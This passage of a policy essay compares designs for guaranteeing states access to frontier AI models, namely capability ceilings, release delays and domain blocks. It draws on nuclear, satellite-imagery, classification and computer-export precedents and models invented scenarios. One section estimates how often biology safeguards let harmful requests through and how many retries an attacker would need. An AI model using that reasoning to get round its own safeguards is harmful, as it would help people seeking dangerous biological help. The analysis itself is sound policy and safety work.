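These cases suggest that governments object most to rules that permanently put them in a lower class. They have sometimes accepted strict limits that apply to everyone, that a joint body can revisit, or that they chose for themselves in exchange for something valuable. A time delay has some of these qualities, since it ends for every model and doesn't require the supplier to judge the recipient. A capability ceiling looks more like the 2004 ban, especially if the supplier's own citizens can use the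 withheld models.

The nuclear comparison has serious limits, though. A state that gives up enrichment still gets fuel as good as anyone's, and a reactor that opens a year late produces the same electricity, whereas an AI model that arrives a year late has lost much of its value. A nuclear supplier's refusal also has more effect, because a centrifuge plant can't be downloaded as some AI models can. If fuel deliveries stop, a reactor can usually run for a year or more on what it has, but a network service can stop within hours. AI also has no equivalent of Article IV, so a recipient would have no legal right to access beyond the agreement itself.

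The access guarantee also requires recipient states to give up more than the Emirates did. They must forgo training frontier models, as the Emirates gave up enrichment, but a ceiling or a delay also restricts the finished models they receive. This is as if the Emirates had renounced enrichment and received weaker fuel.

### Dependence

When the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, many politicians concluded that their countries should build more of their own AI. Nolan (2026) collected the reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore.

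Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but that countries would be wrong not to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

India complained, but it also sought alternatives. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reports that India's IT ministry stopped waiting for Anthropic's best model, began testing critical software with other frontier models, and sped up work on Indian ones. Indian commentators also debated a $5 billion fund and greater use of open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

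An access guarantee would require these governments to give up the remedy their politicians were calling for. The European Commission's technology package, published nine days before the cut-off, aims for an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission has not said exactly where the money will come from. Few governments with plans on that scale will drop them for a promise that a foreign official can suspend. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again after it lifted the June controls.

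Some of these plans may be less attractive than they sound. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that if Europe trails by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not justify the cost of a race. She prefers smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. A government that agreed with her could give up frontier training without losing much, and might want the guarantee as a supplement to those models and alliances.

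Of the three designs, the domain rule makes the recipient most dependent on the supplier, because the recipient has to rely on the supplier's servers. A time delay that ends with a transfer of weights creates the least dependence.

### Discrimination

Other complaints were about who else had access. In May 2026, before the cut-off, Anthropic was sharing Mythos Preview mainly with American companies and government agencies. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that European banks and software firms could not use it to test their own defences. The June order then treated allies and rivals alike as foreigners. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" about being treated differently.

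The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed would have reduced that complaint among its members but made it stronger everywhere else. The partners could have been companies as well as countries, according to a diplomat cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. A local bank might then have received a model that its government's cyber agency could not get.

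Countries outside the G7 have made the argument in broader terms. At their July 2025 summit in Brazil, BRICS leaders issued a statement that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and stressed the needs of developing countries. A year later, at the first UN dialogue on AI to include all 193 members, Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

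China presents itself as the supplier that doesn't discriminate. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperating on innovation. Tanner and colleagues do not report that members will receive any particular model, so membership is not yet a rival guarantee of access. But the organization gives a state that feels slighted by Washington an alternative, and Chinese developers already publish most of the best open-weight models.

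Discrimination is most visible in a domain rule with approved users, because each refusal means that somebody judged a particular hospital or agency unfit. A ceiling provokes the same complaint when ordinary customers elsewhere can buy the model that the recipient state is denied. Even a delay will provoke it if the delay applies only to states that have made the promise. A uniform wait for all foreign customers would be easier to defend, but the supplier would lose a lot of sales.

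### Discretion

Some governments could accept strict controls if they knew the rules and had helped to write them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE has now received this kind of offer for both nuclear reactors and AI.

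The European Commission worried about what a supplier might ask for in return for access. In July its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU wanted more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He added that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". A supplier with wide discretion could use access to press for weaker regulation or a trade concession, and the recipient might never be able to prove that the two were linked.

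A capability ceiling gives the supplier the most room for this and a fixed delay the least. Approval lists under a domain rule come close to the ceiling.

### Lost income

Late or limited access also costs money. Many businesses used Fable 5 in their ordinary work, and India was Anthropic's second-largest market. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. If India signed the twelve-month clause, a competitor in Texas could offer clients the newest model while Tata offered last year's. Tata might avoid the delay by buying access through a foreign office, unless the clause, like the June order, covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

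Governments appear to care more about capacity-building than other groups do. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN dialogue, only governments ranked it first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel argued in its first report that the AI divide also comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. Guaranteed access does not by itself reduce that inequality, and a promise not to build frontier AI may make it worse. A supplier could offset some of the loss by paying for training, local data centres or work on adapting models.

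The time delay provokes this objection most directly, because every industry waits whether or not its use of AI is dangerous. A fixed ceiling may hold industry back less at first and more later, once the recipient is limited to old models. The domain rule provokes the objection least, since most commercial work can start on the day of release.

### The supplier's side

Suppliers have good reasons for some of this. Anthropic disputed the June order, but it agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. It also said that every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses and that someone would probably bypass a model's defences entirely. If that happened to a model with dangerous capabilities, the supplier would need to act within hours, and no sensible government would give up the power to do so to please a recipient.

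Access also helps competitors, who can train a model on a more capable one's answers, a technique called distillation. The Business Times reports that efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to prevent it have slowed Chinese developers. Each new country with guaranteed access gives the supplier more accounts to watch. A distilled model might then be released as a free download, closing the lag that made the guarantee valuable.

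President Trump has been blunter. "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot," he told Axios, criticising Europe for losing its way. On this view, countries that did not take the risks of building frontier AI have no claim to the newest models, and allies earn access by helping the United States stay ahead. That position is coherent when bargaining with states that have promised nothing. It works badly for an access guarantee, because the recipient has already made a promise in return for access, and the supplier would be asking for something more.

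The security arguments justify an emergency power to suspend a model and strong controls against copying. They don't justify a delay longer than the open-weight lag, or a ceiling on skills that anyone can download. A supplier could give way on those points at little cost to safety:

> (1) The Supplier shall give the Recipient terms at least as favourable as those it gives any other state that has made the same promise. (2) When an open-weight model of comparable capability becomes available, the Supplier shall supply the withheld model within thirty days, unless it exceeds the threshold for pandemic weapons. (3) The Recipient may use, host and adapt any open-weight model. (4) If the Supplier or its government suspends all access for more than thirty days, the Recipient may develop frontier AI until access returns.

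Under Paragraph 1, which borrows from the Emirates' agreement, a concession to one difficult recipient would go to all of them, so the supplier may try to limit the paragraph to one region. Paragraph 4 is weaker than it looks, because the nineteen-day cut-off in June would not have triggered it, and a state that had let its programme lapse could not restart one in a few months anyway. Such a state might do better to ask for a sealed copy of an older model's weights, stored in its own territory, which it could open if access stopped.

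## How other technologies combined ceilings with delays

The United States has tried most of these arrangements on satellite images, government secrets, fast computers and, briefly, AI models. Each time, officials had to decide how much danger justified a restriction and whether it would expire automatically or last until someone lifted it.

### Satellite images

Companies measure a satellite image's sharpness by the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. A 1992 law and a 1994 presidential directive let American companies launch satellites with a resolution of one metre or better, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. Each company needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, which could cap the sharpness of the images it sold.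 A January 2006 licence capped black-and-white images at half a metre, according to GeoEye's *Private Remote Sensing System License Summary*.

GeoEye's next satellite could take images at a resolution of 0.41 metres. The US government and any foreign government it chose could receive them at full resolution, but GeoEye had to lower the resolution to 0.5 metres for commercial customers. An AI supplier could similarly give the recipient a weaker version of a new model on the day of release.

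The government also planned to delay the release of images. When the company Space Imaging won a licence for half-metre images in December 2000, the rules required it to wait 24 hours before releasing them, according to AFCEA's *Satellite Images Capture Picture Perfect Future*. Cole (2001), in *Space*, says the aim was to stop an enemy from using the images to target American forces almost in real time. A day's wait suits that aim because a column of tanks will have moved by then, and the wait barely affects a mapmaker. But the satellite was not due for launch until 2004, and there seems to be no published evidence that the delay protected anyone.

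A 2014 satellite imagery licence combined a ceiling with a delay. *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery* reports that the government lowered the company's resolution limit from 0.5 to 0.25 metres. DigitalGlobe could immediately sell the sharpest images from its existing satellites, but it could not sell 0.31-metre images from its new satellite, WorldView-3, until six months after that satellite began operating.

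These limits worked less well as other countries launched satellites. *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* (Vedda, 2017) lists satellites with a resolution of one metre or sharper that twelve other countries had launched or planned. Vedda thinks strict American export controls partly caused this by prompting governments to invest in their own systems. American companies were still absent from the commercial market for radar images because of their own government's rules.

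### The limit on images of Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which restricts satellite images of one country, Israel. American companies may collect or distribute these images only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those already on commercial sale (text in Brothers, 2020, *Kyl-Bingaman Update*). An analyst told NPR (2023) that the United States doesn't give its own territory this protection.

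The amendment created a relative ceiling, which should have risen as foreign companies improved, but the limit stayed at two metres for more than twenty years. Foreign firms had been selling sharper images of Israel since 2012, but hardly anyone had noticed, according to Zerbini and Fradley's *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*. The Commerce Department did not change the limit to 0.4 metres until July 2020, when it found that such images were "readily and consistently available" from non-American sources, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. At the new limit, each pixel covers a twenty-fifth of the area it did before. For about eight years, the old limit had cost American companies sales while withholding less and less from anyone willing to buy abroad.

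NOAA now reviews the finding regularly and invites the public to send evidence of sharper images, according to Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA's Findings on Satellite Imagery of Israel* (2020). That invitation would improve the access guarantee too. The clause proposed earlier obliges the supplier to hand over a withheld model once a comparable open-weight one appears, but doesn't specify who decides that this has happened. The parties could add:

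> If the Recipient submits evidence that anyone can readily obtain a model of comparable capability, the Joint Panel shall rule on it within thirty days. If the Panel misses the deadline, the Supplier shall supply the withheld model. This clause does not apply to models withheld because of pandemic weapons.

### Conditions that expire

Since 2020, NOAA has sorted satellites into three tiers under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). A satellite is in Tier 1 if a company outside the American licensing system already sells substantially the same images, in Tier 2 if only American licensees do, and in Tier 3 if nobody does. A satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign companies start selling comparable images, and to a higher one only if its owner asks to change the licence.

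Only Tier 3 satellites can receive extra temporary conditions, which last up to a year. The year begins when the government first obtains images good enough to judge what the satellite can do. The Commerce Department can extend a condition twice, by up to a year each time. After three years, the condition can continue only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally requests it.

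Before imposing a condition, the department must consider six points, including whether the risk is specific, whether the condition would work and whether the government could reduce the risk in a less restrictive way. But the department must accept the Defense or State secretary's view of those points unless it takes the dispute to a higher level, so the official who wants the restriction largely decides whether it is justified.

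Even so, most of the first conditions expired. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that NOAA removed 39 of them on 19 July 2023, including all the temporary conditions then in force on one common type of radar satellite. A small number stayed at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who has to revalidate them every year. The three years were meant to give the government time to find other protections, which is the same reasoning as the argument for adaptation time. The announcement lists the lifted limits but doesn't describe any protections that replaced them, so it is better evidence that the restrictions ended than that the wait made anyone safer.

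The licences also require American operators to offer any government images of its own territory on request, without delay and on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it.

### The blackout of 2026

The war with Iran showed that these rules do little to protect customers when the government asks a company to withhold images. On 6 March 2026 the American company Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf by four days. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the company extended the delay to fourteen days on 11 March and made it indefinite on 4 April. By then the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the region voluntarily. The government has never formally used its licensing power to order a company to stop.

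The government worried that Iran would use the images to choose targets. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told the magazine that a two-week delay solved that problem, but doubted that an indefinite one added anything. There was no evidence that Iran had used American companies' images, and it had other sources, reportedly including China. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that Kevin O'Connell, who once ran the Office of Space Commerce, said competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places.

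In July, Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to the Russian article *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026). Access to the region was still only partial in November. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how some Gulf states were looking for satellite images of their own by September.

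Planet had commercial reasons to agree, since the US government is the largest customer of companies like it. An AI supplier might respond in the same way. A clause borrowed from the satellite rules should therefore cover requests as well as orders:

> When a model has a dangerous ability that no other available model has, the Supplier may restrict the Recipient's use of that ability for one year. It may extend the restriction twice, for up to a year each time, if it satisfies the Joint Panel that the risk is specific and that no milder measure would work. These limits apply whether the Supplier acts by choice, by order or at its government's request.

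### Secrets that age and secrets that don't

Ordinary American government secrets have something close to a time delay. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, made historically valuable records public automatically on 31 December of the year they turned 25, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. Agencies could claim exemptions for nine kinds of information, such as the names of human sources, war plans still in force, and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Most exempt records still had to be released after 50 years. Human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction could stay secret longer, but an agency needed an interagency panel's approval to withhold them beyond 75 years.

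Nuclear weapons data follow a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment it exists and stays secret, however old it is, until the government decides that publishing it carries no undue risk. The act works like a capability ceiling. A ceiling suits both nuclear and pandemic weapons because the information stays dangerous as it ages, and a bomb design that worked in 1945 would still work today.

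In the 1990s, officials found nuclear data, which was exempt from automatic release, in files that were due to open automatically. Congress responded in 1998 by requiring agencies to check such files page by page unless they were highly unlikely to contain nuclear data. This one exception for the most dangerous material made much of the automatic system manual. A supplier that releases its models after a delay, but continues to withhold any that could help make pandemic weapons, would likewise have to test every model, and should do so before the delay ends.

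The 25-year deadline, which President Clinton introduced in 1995, succeeded in getting records released, although slowly. Agencies declassified roughly 200 million pages in each of the next two years, compared with an average of about 13 million a year from 1980 to 1994. But Clinton and his successor postponed the first automatic release from 2000 to the end of 2006.

It is harder to tell whether nuclear secrecy has worked. Few states have built the bomb, but enriched uranium and plutonium are also very hard to make. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and gave up after a newspaper published similar information. An agreement could use both kinds of rule:

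> The Supplier shall supply each withheld model twenty-four months after its release, without further review, unless the Joint Panel has found that it exceeds the threshold for pandemic weapons. The Supplier shall not supply a model above that threshold because of its age alone, but the Panel shall review each such model every year and publish its reasons for continuing to withhold it.

### Export limits on fast computers

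In the 1990s the US government controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 it sorted countries into four groups. Close allies could buy almost any computer, while embargoed states could buy almost none. A group that included China, Russia, India and Israel could buy computers without a licence up to a speed limit, which was at first much lower for military buyers.

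| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every sixteen months. Manufacturers built powerful computers from the same mass-produced processors they put in office machines, so each new generation of chips pushed more ordinary products over the limit. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement joking that the government had classified its new desktop computer as a weapon. If officials had not raised the limits, they would have had to license a growing number of routine sales.

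The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The study argued that a limit makes sense only if it falls between the most powerful computer that governments can't realistically control and the least powerful one that can do the military work they want to prevent. If computers that governments can't control become powerful enough to do that work, controls can no longer prevent it.

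Governments found it hard to control computers that were small, cheap and sold by the thousand through dealers, especially if buyers could make them faster by adding processors. A room-sized machine was easy to track if the manufacturer sold it directly and had to maintain it. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and predicted that the figure would reach 7,000 by 1997.

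For AI models, the bottom of the range is the best open-weight model, and the top is the least capable model that could cause the feared harm. For some kinds of hacking, the best open-weight model may already be capable enough to cause that harm.

The evidence that the computer limits worked is poor. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found little evidence for the study's estimate of what was uncontrollable, and complained that officials hadn't properly assessed what foreign militaries could do with faster machines. In 2000 the same office called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link small computers together to do the work of a large one.

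Congress made it harder to keep the limits up to date. After the sale to the Russian laboratory, it required exporters to give notice of many sales, and made the president wait 180 days before raising the level at which this duty began. With speeds doubling every sixteen months, computers became about 30 per cent faster during that wait. A drafter who wants to avoid this could write:

> The Joint Panel shall review each threshold every six months, and any increase shall take effect on the day the Panel agrees to it. If the Panel misses a review, the threshold shall lapse until the review is complete, unless it concerns pandemic weapons.

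### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It was the first American export control on the weights of AI models. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries and territories could get exemptions, but most other applicants could expect a refusal.

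The Diffusion Rule did not restrict open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the ceiling would have risen as open models improved. The same kind of relative threshold had already been proposed for most harms in Annex A, but the rule's version depended largely on training compute. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1, then among the biggest open-weight models, so an open developer would have needed more than two and a half times as much compute to reach the rule's fixed threshold.

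Within a week, compute proved a poor guide to ability. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. Pre-training its underlying model had taken roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Judging open models only by their training compute would have led officials to think open developers were much further behind than they were.

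Foreign governments objected more to the rule's limits on chips, which varied by country group. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the eighteen favoured countries, while Poland, Portugal and others faced caps on chip purchases. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was in America's interest. China also protested, and Nvidia, the main maker of the chips, called the rule misguided.

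The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Because companies never had to comply, nobody can know whether the ceiling on weights would have kept dangerous models from anyone.

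Piecemeal measures followed the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. On the day it announced the withdrawal, the Commerce Department issued guidance about Chinese AI chips and about using American chips to train Chinese models. The government then negotiated with individual states, including the Emirates, and later added the chip-licensing rule of November 2026. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further than the Diffusion Rule by cutting off access over a network. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted the export of weights but let a Polish hospital keep using a model that way, which the directive did not allow.

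Training compute could still serve as a cheap first screen, because the supplier knows it before anyone has tested the model:

> The Supplier shall notify the Joint Panel of every closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Panel shall test it under Schedule 2. The Supplier shall not withhold a model solely because of its training compute.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed that figure in February 2025. The parties would therefore need to raise it from time to time or accept that the panel will test almost every frontier model.

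### Who has to ask for more time

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless somebody renews it. Only some of these American rules have one, and under the others nothing is released until an official acts.

| Restriction | If nobody acts | Who has to act to change that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary satellite conditions | They expire | The Secretary of Defense or State, in person after three years |
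| Limit on images of Israel | It stays | The Commerce Department, by finding sharper images on sale |
| Ordinary secrets at 25 years | They become public | The agency that wants an exemption |
| Nuclear weapons data | They stay secret | The Energy Department |
| Computer speed limits | They stay, and cover more ordinary machines | The president, sometimes after a wait set by Congress |

The Diffusion Rule is hard to place in the table because it had no expiry date, but part of its threshold would have changed as open models advanced.

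The rules in the first and third rows put the burden on the official who wants to keep withholding something. The record of both suggests that this leads to releases, though sometimes late. Without that burden, a limit can become outdated. The limit on images of Israel stayed years out of date because only the department could change it, even though the companies that lost sales had every reason to complain.

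A sunset date doesn't help if renewal is too easy. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the computer limits, expired in 1994. President Clinton kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, and presidents relied on emergency powers for most of the next 24 years, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. Each renewal took little more than a notice. Under the satellite rules, by contrast, a cabinet secretary has to request renewal personally and give reasons, and most of the first conditions lapsed.

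An access agreement could likewise require a minister in the supplier's government to sign each extension and send the reasons to the recipient's parliament, which would make officials less likely to renew a restriction out of habit. For pandemic weapons, the parties may prefer the nuclear default, under which restrictions stay in place if a deadline is missed. The recipient should then have the right to demand a review, since the supplier loses nothing by forgetting to hold one.

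## Five access rules applied to the same series of models

This example is invented. A supplier releases six models, A to F, one every six months starting at month 0. Their general scores are 100, 141, 200, 283, 400 and 566, so scores double every year. C and all later models exceed a threshold for dangerous biology, and D and all later models also exceed one for cyber attacks. The recipient uses the models over a network, under one of five rules:

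1. Permanent ceiling: the supplier never provides a model that exceeds either threshold.
2. Plain delay: the supplier provides every model twelve months after release, with nothing blocked.
3. Domain blocks: the supplier provides every model on release, but blocks sensitive biology and cyber work in all of them, including A and B.
4. Delay with a biology block: the supplier provides every model after twelve months, with cyber work open and sensitive biology blocked for good.
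5. Renewable hold: the supplier provides a model on release if it is below both thresholds. It holds any other model for twelve months, and may renew the hold twice, for twelve months each time, if it gives reasons. When the hold ends, nothing is blocked.

Sensitive biology here means work such as virology and toxicology. A doctor could still ask any of the models about a blood test.

In the example, the models cross the biology threshold six months before the cyber threshold. This order follows OpenAI's experience. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a web browser, as High in biology. That December, the company's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* still put its best coding model below High in cyber. In February 2026, about seven months after ChatGPT agent, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* announced the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cyber.

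Real models come out more often than those in this series. Epoch AI lists GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026, or roughly one every two months. At that pace, the supplier would have about six models, rather than two, on a twelve-month hold at any time, and might have to argue for renewing each hold.

### What the recipient has

The percentages compare the recipient's best model with the newest one on sale. We assume for now that the tests are accurate, the blocks never fail and nobody publishes a comparable open-weight model.

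| Rule | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest model on sale | C (200) | E (400) | F (566) |
| 1. Permanent ceiling | B, 71% | B, 35% | B, 25% |
| 2. Plain delay | A, 50% | C, 50% | D, 50% |
| 3. Domain blocks | C, 100%, without sensitive biology or cyber | E, 100%, without sensitive biology or cyber | F, 100%, without sensitive biology or cyber |
| 4. Delay with a biology block | A, 50%, without sensitive biology | C, 50%, without sensitive biology | D, 50%, without sensitive biology |
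| 5. Renewable hold, never renewed | B, 71% | C, 50% | D, 50% |
| 5. Renewable hold, always renewed | B, 71% | B, 35% | B, 25% |

After a year, the permanent ceiling looks more generous than the plain delay, because the recipient already has B under the ceiling. The two are level at month 18. From month 24 the ceiling is worse for the recipient, whose share of the frontier score halves every year after that. A government that judged the agreement by its first year would overestimate how generous the ceiling is.

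The renewable hold starts like the ceiling. If the supplier never renews, the hold becomes a plain delay at month 24, because by then every new model is over a threshold. If the supplier always renews, C arrives at month 48, and from then on the recipient is three years behind and has an eighth of the frontier score.

In biology, domain blocks can leave users worse off than the permanent ceiling. At month 30, a virologist under the ceiling can use B for anything. Under domain blocks, the virologist gets no help with virology, while colleagues in accounting can use F. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reduced this problem by sending requests flagged by its classifiers to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95 per cent of sessions never used the weaker model. If the supplier in the example sent blocked biology requests to B, the virologist would be no worse off than under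 the ceiling.

### When the tests are wrong

If testers miss the biology hazard in C, the recipient gets C at month 12, the day it goes on sale, under both the permanent ceiling and the renewable hold. Under the plain delay, the recipient gets C at month 24, which leaves a year to find the mistake, though the supplier would need an exception in the agreement to act on it. Nothing changes under the two rules that block biology, because they block the subject whatever the tests show.

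Sending blocked requests to a weaker model would partly undo that protection, because the supplier would pick the best model it believed to be below the biology threshold, which after the missed test would be C.

OpenAI's tests show how easily such a mistake could happen. One test asked models to pick the one protein design in five that attaches to its target. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra got none right, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model overall, scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI has retired that test, partly because some versions of the model picked up a clue from the name of a computer setting. It says the pass marks for several of the replacements are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of fourteen outside experts. Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting whether altered AAV shells would assemble properly, against a provisional pass mark of 0.600. A different panel of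 experts might have set the pass mark below Astra's score.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly place B above the biology threshold. The permanent ceiling then limits the recipient to A for good, and at month 30 A's score is 18 per cent of the frontier score. Under the renewable hold, B arrives at month 18 instead of month 6, unless the supplier renews. The mistake does not affect the plain delay. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber only because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Under a permanent ceiling, the same caution could permanently deny the recipient a harmless model.

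### Faster progress

If scores double every six months instead of every year, the six models score 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200. At month 30, the recipient's share falls to about 6 per cent under the permanent ceiling and 25 per cent under the plain delay, but stays at 100 per cent under domain blocks.

Those figures are based on the same thresholds as before, between B and C for biology and between C and D for cyber. But if dangerous skill rises with the general score, faster progress also means that models cross the thresholds sooner. B would now score 200, as C did before, so it would be over the biology threshold. The permanent ceiling would then leave the recipient with A, at 3 per cent.

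A six-month doubling time is a fair assumption for hacking. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On METR's broader measure, the recent doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, the recipient's share at month 30 would be about 10 per cent under the plain delay and 1 per cent under the ceiling.

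Any such score also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. Lyptus Research estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. An agreement that promised a fixed share of the frontier score would also have to specify the token budget for testing.

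### When open-weight models catch up

Suppose open-weight models trail the newest model by nine months. Anyone can then download a model equal to A from month 9, B from month 15, C from month 21 and D from month 27. A recipient under the plain delay gets the same abilities at months 12, 18, 24 and 30, so it is behind the open-weight models for three months in every six. Under the permanent ceiling, it falls behind them at month 21 and never catches up.

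Adding a biology block to the delay achieves little here. The recipient gets C at month 24, three months after an open-weight equal becomes available. If that model is as good at biology as C, the block withholds only what a capable laboratory could already download. It might still stop someone who lacks the hardware or skill to run a large open model. Domain blocks do more because they start on the day of release. They keep C's biology skills out of reach for nine months, and D's cyber skills out of reach for nine months from month 18.

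The assumed nine-month lag is longer than most recent estimates. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that its own short estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

If the lag were six months, a recipient under the plain delay would always be one model behind the free models it could download. At month 30, it would have D, while the free models would match E. It would also have no financial reason to wait for the delayed model. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

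### When the blocks fail

If people in the recipient state send 100 harmful biology requests a month from month 12, when C first makes such help possible, they will have sent 1,800 by month 30. Under the permanent ceiling, none of these requests reach a dangerous model. Under the plain delay, or a hold that the supplier never renews, the 600 sent after month 24 do, and none of them are blocked.

For the two rules with a biology block, the total depends on how often the block fails. In SecureBio's tests for OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards refused 66.2 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, and GPT-6 Astra's refused 82.9 per cent. The table applies those rates, and a much better one, to the invented requests.

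| Harmful requests that get through | Answered by month 30 under domain blocks | Answered by month 30 under the delay with a biology block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18 | 6 |
| 17.1% (Astra) | 308 | 103 |
| 33.8% (Sol) | 608 | 203 |

At Sol's failure rate, domain blocks have let through about as many answers by month 30 as a plain delay with no block, but fewer after that. From month 24 onwards, the plain delay adds 100 answers a month and the blocks add 34, so by month 60 the totals are 3,600 for the delay and about 1,620 for the blocks.

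Counting answers overstates the danger if a single answer is of little use. OpenAI worries less about a single failure because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. An attacker who needs ten answers and retries each request until it works would make about 30 requests on average at Sol's failure rate, 58 at Astra's and 1,000 if the block failed only 1 per cent of the time. More attempts give the supplier more chances to notice and close the account. These averages assume that each retry succeeds or fails independently, whereas an attacker who finds one trick that works every time needs only ten requests.

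Stricter blocking also stops more legitimate work. Sol allowed 99 per cent of SecureBio's harmless requests and Astra 95.3 per cent. At those rates, if a health service sent 10,000 such requests, Sol would block 100 and Astra 470.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms before it loosened Fable 5's biology block in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for better safeguards would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. This favours blocking some queries over delaying the whole model, at least for people who don't work in biology.

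### Scoring the rules

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) and are matters of judgement.

| Rule | Predictability | Safety value | Verifiability | Acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Permanent ceiling | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Plain delay | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3. Domain blocks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
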